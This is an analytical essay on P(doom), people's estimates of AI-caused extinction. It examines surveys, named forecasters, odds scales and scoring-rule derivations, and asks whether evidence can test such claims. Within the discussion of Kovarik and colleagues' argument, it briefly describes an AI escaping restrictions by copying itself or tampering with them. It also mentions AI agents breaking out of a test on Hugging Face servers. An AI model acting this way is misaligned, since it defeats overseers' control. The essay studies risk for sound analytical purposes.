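# Setting reasonable ranges for AI risk probability estimates that evidence cannot test

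## What the estimates claim and how far apart they are

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and it remained insiders' slang for years. Newspapers began using it in 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. Estimates range from almost zero to almost one, and the field has not agreed on any model or body of data that settles the question.

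People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Even one person's estimate can change considerably with the definition. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would take over. Lists of P(doom) figures tend to include the 50% estimate. Estimates also differ in their deadlines (some have none) and their assumptions. A figure that assumes somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is not comparable with one that allows for the possibility that nobody does.

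### Probabilities and odds

A P(doom) figure is a subjective probability. It represents how strongly someone expects an event and is not based on a measured frequency. Someone who gives 10% expects the catastrophe about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one black ball from a bag of ten. One can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on a tenth of those days, but there is no such series of cases for extinction.

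The same belief can also take the form of odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

So 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4.

On a logarithmic scale of odds, 0.0001% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 99%, even though 0.0001% and 1% both look close to zero on an ordinary percentage scale. In odds, 0.0001% is 1 to 999,999, 1% is 1 to 99, and 99% is 99 to 1. Going from 0.0001% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10,100, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies them by 9,801. If each step on the logarithmic scale multiplies the odds by ten, both moves are about four steps long.

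That scale suits beliefs because under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that measures its strength. It therefore takes about as much evidence to move someone from one in a million to 1% as from 1% to 99%. Two people who say "basically zero" and "one percent" may need as much evidence to reach agreement as two people who say 1% and 99%.

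Plain percentages are the right measure for expected losses, though. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, a 1% chance means 80 million, and a 99% chance means about 7.9 billion.

### What groups of people answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions), gave them background material and had them debate before giving final answers. The 29 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them answered 0.25% or less, and a quarter answered 12% or more. The 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

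That is an eightfold gap between the two groups, and the gaps within each group are much larger. The highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero, and some participants answered exactly zero, which cannot be placed on a logarithmic scale. Most of the AI experts' answers ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty. The answers also depended on the deadline. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, nearly four thousand times lower than their median for 2100. All these people answered before ChatGPT came out, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would say now.

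AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has put a broader question to far more people. It surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues and asks, among other things, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question sets no date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the 1,321 participants who received this wording in the 2023 round gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

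AI Impacts ran its next survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles: 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th, with answers as high as 100%. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything seems a little too strong, because three quarters of these researchers gave 1% or more, so most of them agree at least that the risk is not negligible. The gap between 1% and 25% is also small compared with the disagreements in the tournament.

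The sample may not represent AI researchers in general. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about one in ten. Portfolio also reports that the researchers who ran the survey think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

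Groups that gather because of AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience of a public event at Harvard on the subject had a median of around 50% before it began, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes partly to self-selection. Nobody seems to have surveyed a gathering of convinced sceptics. Their median would presumably be tiny, and it should be discounted for self-selection just as these should.

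Another set of percentages is often quoted with these but should be kept separate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 experts. On a business-as-usual path, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic here means something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but it is about one person in 8,000, which is far short of extinction. Scribner's article shows a chart of these figures under a headline about AI killing everyone.

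### Named people at both ends

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, is the best-known person to put the risk near zero. Scribner reports that he regards any guess as a wild one but also thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." In 2024 he put the probability below 0.01%, and lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

These comparisons are hard to turn into one number. Aird (2020) compiled a database of older estimates, and it includes the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for existential catastrophe by 2120: about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. At Ord's rates, LeCun's two comparisons set ceilings a thousandfold apart. (LeCun never adopted Ord's rates, and a nuclear holocaust could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.)

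At the other end, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is above 95%. Many well-known people fall in between. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". In video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with current and former employees of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. The Czech site SMARTmania, which reports this in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, adds that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not call them representative.

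The table places some of these figures on the logarithmic scale. The figures do not all refer to the same event or deadline, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the distance between them is real disagreement.

| Probability | Odds | Powers of ten from even odds | Who gave it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 | Superforecasters' median, extinction by 2030 |
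| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.0 | LeCun's upper limit in 2024 |
| 0.38% | 1 to 262 | −2.4 | Superforecasters' median, extinction by 2100 |
| 3% | 1 to 32 | −1.5 | AI experts' median, extinction by 2100 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −1.0 | AI researchers' median in December 2024, extinction or severe disempowerment, no date |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −0.5 | Summit attendees' median, extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
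| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | Irving, extinction, no date |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +1.3 | Yudkowsky's lower limit |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | +4.0 | Yampolskiy |

Earlier estimates also varied widely. Aird's database includes Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from unaligned AI over a century and James Fodor's 0.05%, given in reply and covering only one route to catastrophe. Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude, and Fodor wrote that his "should not be taken very seriously."

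### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his most widely viewed post, showing 24.1 million views. In it, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," but he gave no probability.

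Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* adds that Hubinger called the extinction risk from present chatbots low but was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve their successors.

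The two statements soon ran together. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept Hubinger's figure with Hubinger's time span. So did the body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of that same article, however, credits the figure to Anthropic "researchers" and has AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline attached to Hubinger's number. The slip is bigger than it looks. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, "this decade" to 2030 at the latest. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. (Hubinger did not say how he spreads it.)

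A few days later, Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the BBC that the figure, a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years, "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate," International Business Times reports. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." In August he had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% and said that anyone who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported him as saying that there is a 10% chance. Calling someone else's estimate not unreasonable is a weaker claim than asserting it, because a person can consistently say the same of 3% and 30%.

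Christiano also gave a sharp warning, but no percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." That wording would fit a wide range of probabilities.

Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's more than 10%, Amodei's 10% to 25% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are estimates for different claims, although International Business Times presents them as estimates for the same one. Hubinger's is for every human dying within ten years, Amodei's is for a catastrophe for civilisation with no date attached, and Yudkowsky's depends on somebody building superhuman AI with present methods.

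### What "extreme" means

An extreme estimate here is one that is close to 0 or 1 and at either end of the published spread. Calling an estimate extreme is not a judgment of the reasoning behind it. The clearest examples are LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.99%, which each put the odds at 9,999 to 1, in opposite directions. Other cases are less clear. The superforecasters' 0.38% is close to zero, but half of that group gave lower figures, so it hardly counts as an end of the spread. Yudkowsky's 95% counts because so few people go higher, although in odds it is no further from even than the 5% that AI researchers gave as their median in 2023. Few people would call that 5% extreme, which suggests that people usually see confidence in doom as more extreme than equal confidence in safety.

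A panel, agency, research community or editorial board that must act on AI risk estimates should take several steps in order. It should first separate the parts of the dispute that evidence can test from the parts it cannot. It should then decide what standing to give the extreme figures at both ends, before it knows which of its own members hold them. Next, it can collect estimates, writing down the event, deadline and conditions and using questions that don't suggest an answer. It should then judge which estimates rest on defensible reasoning, form a range from those, and choose policies that make sense across that range. Finally, it should report the range and what would change it, and revise it when that happens.

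## Checking what evidence can and cannot test

Before a group estimates how likely a catastrophe is, it should write down what would count as one, the date by which it would have to happen, and what the group assumes people will do about the risk before then.

The date can matter a great deal. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including AI halving the human population, the answers were 40% and 30%. Karger concludes that the groups disagree largely about timing, but the date and the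 definition changed together, so these answers don't show how much each contributed. Either way, a group that recorded only its estimates for 2100 would misunderstand its own disagreement.

The assumption about how people will respond to a risk is harder to fix. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard. Beard, Rowe and Fox, who wrote it, generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was estimated, but suspect that this "business as usual" assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and new laws.

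For AI, even business as usual is hard to define, as a reader pointed out in a comment on an essay discussed below. Asteroids come whether or not people do anything, so one can estimate the risk without human action and then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. AI wouldn't exist without human action, and it is hard to imagine AI getting more capable with no work on safety, because companies want products that do what customers ask. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless, which seems too strong. A group can stipulate a policy and ask everyone to estimate the risk in the same imagined world. It should not compare an estimate that assumes governments will intervene with one that assumes they won't, or use a low estimate that depends on precautions as an argument against taking them.

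A workable version of the claim might be that AI causes human extinction before 2101, while laws and safety spending stay roughly as they were in 2026. The group can then ask which parts of the claim any evidence bears on.

### Past frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: point to how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a model they both accept, or ask to be trusted because of a good track record. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. They reposted the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not object to numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises one of the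 forecasting panels described below. Whether governments should ignore such figures is a separate question from whether anyone can test them.

Car insurers estimate risk from the frequency of accidents among similar drivers, who are their reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for one-off political events. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

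People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected the candidate reference classes and found that the starting probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 2,000, so reference classes can't settle the dispute. But the range excludes both one in a million and 99%, so anyone who holds either figure for extinction by 2070 must have relied on some further argument.

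The historical record also could not contain a human extinction, however high the risk had been, because nobody would have survived to record it. Beard and colleagues call this the anthropic shadow.

Scientists can use observed frequencies and physics to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and can extrapolate from how often impacts of different energies occur to large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies for a long time and cause agriculture to collapse worldwide. These methods answer the physical part of the question well, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid, as the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk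 estimates are so uncertain*. AI risk is harder to estimate because nearly all of the uncertainty is about people and technology.

### A model that both sides accept

Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by assuming it will need about as many computations as a brain performs, and estimating that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those in asteroid modelling, and point out that such models don't address loss of control. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly didn't use quantitative models when explaining how likely powerful AI was to turn out badly.

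People who agree on a model may still disagree widely about the probability. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the risk that flu research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their answers were more than seven orders of magnitude apart because they interpreted the same kind of historical data differently.

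In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain to be informative about the standard argument for extinction risk from AI. They suspect any such model would be too complicated to analyse.

They start from a hypothesis that they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

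1. People can't specify what they value perfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It can work through people, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or do something that its designers didn't foresee.

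Each step adds a requirement for the model. A model with an action labelled "harm" can't be used to test whether harm is hard to specify. It must be possible to dismantle nearly everything in the modelled world, and extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also include at least one of the ways round restrictions, such as other agents who react flexibly or the means to make copies. Its makers must have tried to describe reality. Finally, for a rigorous result, experts must be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this last requirement, while a perfect simulation of the real world meets all the others but not this one.

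So a model that is detailed enough is probably too complex to solve. Nobody should run an experiment that tests the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and indirect experiments tend to require more powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that AI extinction "might be a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods."

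This is a good argument, but it establishes less than that phrase suggests. They show that each demand makes a model more complicated, but they don't prove that meeting every demand would make a model unmanageable. A model also needs to meet them all only if it has to test the whole argument at once, and they accept that researchers could split the question and study the pieces separately. For example, the columnist Tim Harford mentions the recent hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents got out of the test that was supposed to contain them. The hack provides evidence about the step on restrictions, and getting that evidence didn't require anyone to risk extinction deliberately.

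A proof of the hypothesis wouldn't establish anyone's P(doom), including Yudkowsky's 95%. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, and it leaves open how much optimisation would be fatal and whether anybody will build a system capable of it. Disproving it wouldn't confirm LeCun's 0.01% either, since people could still use AI to kill each other.

### A record of skill

The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have done well before. Judging their past forecasts requires a scoring rule, a formula that grades probability forecasts once outcomes are known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

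Small probabilities are hard to tell apart with either rule. Suppose one person gives an event 1%, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their logarithmic scores differ by 0.01. On an ordinary question where the event does happen, the scores for 60% and 70% differ by 0.15, fifteen times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. To have a 95% chance that F scores better than G, we would need to score on the order of a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score.

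The calculation goes as follows. Call G's floor e, so that e = 0.01. F and G follow different rules only for events whose true probability p is below e. On such an event, F's expected advantage is

logarithmic: p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

Brier: (e − p)²

Averaged over all events, including the great majority where F has no advantage, these come to about e²/4 = 0.000025 and e³/3 = 0.00000033.

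Luck swamps advantages this small. From one question to the next, a forecaster's score has a variance of about 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and 0.04 under the Brier rule. (Narayanan and Kapoor use 0.1 for both.) When F and G answer different questions, their luck doesn't cancel, so the variance of the difference between two scores is twice as large, about 0.5 or 0.08. For a 95% chance of F winning, the expected advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations of the difference in average scores, which gives

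N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference) / (advantage)²

This comes to about 2 billion forecasts each under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they dropped the constants and kept only 1/e⁴ and 1/e⁶. Including the constants makes their case slightly stronger.

But the result depends on F and G answering different questions. Suppose they answer the same ones. Whenever the true probability is 1% or more, they give the same forecast and get the same score, and luck cancels completely. They differ only on the 1% of questions below the floor. If such an event doesn't happen, F gains about e − p on G under the logarithmic score. If it does happen, F loses ln(e/p). The average advantage is still e²/4, but the variance of the difference falls from about 0.5 to about e²/4 as well. (That the two expressions match is a coincidence.)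 So

N = 1.645² × (e²/4) / (e²/4)² ≈ 10.8/e²

which is about 108,000 at a floor of 1%. Under the Brier score the variance is about e⁴/3 and N is about 8.1/e², or 81,000. Roughly 10/e² is therefore right for both rules, and the Brier score's huge disadvantage disappears.

The formula is approximate because it treats luck as a bell curve, and 108,000 questions would contain only about five events that had a true probability below 1% and happened anyway. An exact calculation for those events gives F about a 93% chance of winning under the logarithmic score. Reaching 95% takes about 140,000 questions, which is the same order of magnitude.

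Most of those questions also don't help to tell F from G, because only the ones below the floor do. A test using only events with true probabilities below 1% would need between 1,000 and 1,500 questions, which is a lot of work, but an organisation could do it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore wrong in general, though it is right about ordinary track records.

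They also say that scoring is extremely sensitive to underestimation, because anyone who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. But a forecaster who rounded everything below 1% down to zero would incur that penalty only about once every 20,000 questions. It would take about 60,000 questions to be 95% sure of catching them, which is not much easier than catching G. Under the Brier score, rounding down to zero adds e³/3 to the average penalty, exactly as much as G's floor does. Both rules treat an event and its absence alike, so the numbers for G also apply to someone who never goes above 99%.

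The derivation is relevant to P(doom) because it shows that a group could find out who is good at estimating small probabilities in general, if it gave everyone the same large set of rare-event questions. It doesn't help much with tiny probabilities. For a floor of one in a million, 10/e² is ten trillion, and even a test made up only of events below the floor would need about ten million questions. The derivation also assumes that the events are independent and that F is otherwise perfect, but real forecasters make other errors that would hide the effect of a floor.

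Even if a forecaster had a perfect record on rare events, that skill might not transfer to forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because forecasting elections has so little to do with aliens. Skill at forecasting rare storms or coups might be slightly better evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, but nobody knows how much better.

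### How forecasters have done so far

The tournament's forecasts can be tested on a small scale, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened.

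| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' better forecasts on AI are only weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, experts working within their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the field they know, which made their forecasts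 more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The four AI results also overlap so much that they are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be.

The institute then checked whether people with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Based on accuracy so far, neither side can claim to have the better forecasters, though this doesn't show that the high and low estimates are equally good.

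More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such results will be better evidence about the speed of AI than about extinction. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger's worried and sceptical groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring them together, and that the best one would close only about one percentage point of their 25-point gap on average.

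### Scoring people against each other

Nobody can score an extinction forecast against the outcome, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a study of the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

The case for scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other rests on two assumptions, which Narayanan and Kapoor question for AI. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, more effort may not help. The second is that forecasters have no better way to predict each other than to look for the truth. That may have held in the 2022 tournament, but its median forecasts are now public, and a participant in a repeat could start from those.

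Reciprocal scoring also gives participants a reason to hide extreme estimates. A participant who expects the others to say 3% does best by answering 3%, whether they privately believe the probability is 50% or one in a million. If estimates converge in later rounds that use this method, that will be weak evidence that anyone has learned anything.

### Smaller losses

Tetlock usually deals with vague predictions by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. The alternative is to forecast smaller harms that people would survive to count.

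In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard whose forecasters are AI models. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the four models used at launch: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

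On 10 September, the models' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A panel of human experts gave 2% for 2050 on a similar question a few months earlier. Harford, writing less than two weeks after the launch, puts the models' figure for 2050 below 5%. If the dashboard's figure really changed that much in so short a time, the forecasts aren't very stable.

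The institute trusts the models because one of them matched superforecasters on its own benchmark in July 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives reasons to doubt such claims in general. It cautions against relying on results from testing models on questions whose answers are already known, because the answers can leak into what a model reads, and it reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on another leaderboard. Even if the parity is real, it applies to ordinary questions, so the problem of transfer affects models as well. The models have presumably also read a great deal of what people have written about P(doom). If so, their agreement with human estimates adds little evidence.

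AIRO covers cumulative harm from sources including cyber incidents, epidemics and AI misalignment, at several levels of severity. The smaller thresholds are more useful because they will produce outcomes to score forecasts against. A threshold can be met by deaths or by an equivalent in illness or money, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so it can be reached without that number of people dying.

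The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its human panel's forecasts on a similar question, whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If such an event happens, both groups see a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies roughly a one-in-six chance overall that it happens by then. Although it would be a good test of the forecasters, it would be a poor test of P(doom). The superforecasters gave the higher figure on this question, but in 2022 they gave a much lower extinction risk than the experts did.

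A clear trend in several years of smaller losses may not extend reliably to extinction. titotal tried this with terrorism, using a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks in which deadlier attacks are regularly rarer. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack within 50 years, a number titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The line's exponent, which sets its steepness, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and a change of just 0.5 alters the answer about 3,000-fold across seven orders of magnitude. AI has caused far too few deaths to draw such a line, and a line based on today's systems wouldn't describe the ones people are worried about.

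### Sorting the parts

The group can now split its written claim into parts. The split below roughly follows the argument that Kovarik and colleagues examined. It covers only cases where people lose control of an AI, so deliberate misuse needs a separate list.

| Part of the claim | What evidence can reach | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work before 2101 | Dated questions about capabilities and economic use | Progress beyond the next few years |
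| Such AI pursues goals that nobody intended | Experiments on present systems | Whether the findings hold for far more capable systems |
| It gets past the restrictions on it | Controlled tests, real incidents | Restrictions and methods of escape that don't exist yet |
| People fail to stop it in time | How governments and companies respond to smaller harms | How they would respond to an opponent smarter than they are |
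| Everyone dies, as opposed to very many people | Physical and biological limits on particular routes | Which route an AI would take |

The top row is the easiest to test, but wording a question so that it is easy to resolve can remove what people wanted to know. More than 1,300 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

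New evidence about one row should change the overall estimate only by changing the probability of that row, which limits its effect. If someone thinks a row is 50% likely to be true, becoming certain of it can at most double their overall estimate, provided the other rows stay the same. Karger's two groups both already gave capability a high probability. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Becoming certain of this would raise a sceptic's overall estimate from 0.1% to about 0.11%. Almost all of the groups' 250-fold disagreement about the risk by 2100 must therefore come from how soon before 2100 they expect such AI to arrive and from the lower rows of the table, where the evidence is weakest.

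## Should extreme estimates set the terms of the debate?

A group that can't test most of its claim still has to decide how much weight to give the most extreme estimates. It could start every discussion from Yudkowsky's 95% or LeCun's 0.01% and have everyone else explain why they differ. It could treat these figures as one input among several. Or it could leave out numbers and discuss the risk in words. Treating the figures as one input seems best, although there are good arguments for the other two options.

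In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" set the terms of the public debate. It was far below the highest estimates, but it startled people who didn't follow the field. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that when Hinton called the figure not unreasonable on the BBC programme Newsnight, the presenter could answer only "Wow. Oh my god." The article complains that journalists hardly asked where the figure came from, and argues that critics should contest the framing, which assumes that the people who build AI must know best what it will do, and not the number. But a group setting ranges still has to examine the number, because its members have already heard it and will probably go on using it if nobody does.

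### The bar for taking a risk seriously

The main argument for giving alarming figures a prominent place comes from risk management. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial against talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

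Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers when NASA officials objected. NASA's managers later told the investigating commission that they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, surveyed NASA's engineers and found they put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

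On the scale of odds, the managers held the extreme estimate, even though the engineers were more alarmed. The managers' figure was five powers of ten from even odds, and the engineers' was two. The case is a good reason to distrust a confident low figure from people who have a schedule to keep, but it doesn't particularly support an estimate of 95%. Price also chose a launch that ended in disaster. Engineers must sometimes have objected to launches that went fine, but those cases don't become famous.

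Price suggests holding AI to the safety standard of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

The threshold in Price's rule is so low that it hardly distinguishes between the published estimates. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030, one in a million, is ten times the limit. The rule is therefore a good argument for discussing extinction risk, but it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 1% and 95%.

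The rule also doesn't determine how much safety a group should demand. NASA's target for a launch, a 1 in 100,000 risk to seven people, amounted to 0.00007 expected deaths. Holding AI to the same expected loss, with eight billion people at risk, would require showing that the chance of extinction was below about one in 100 trillion. Nobody could show this for either AI or a ban on AI.

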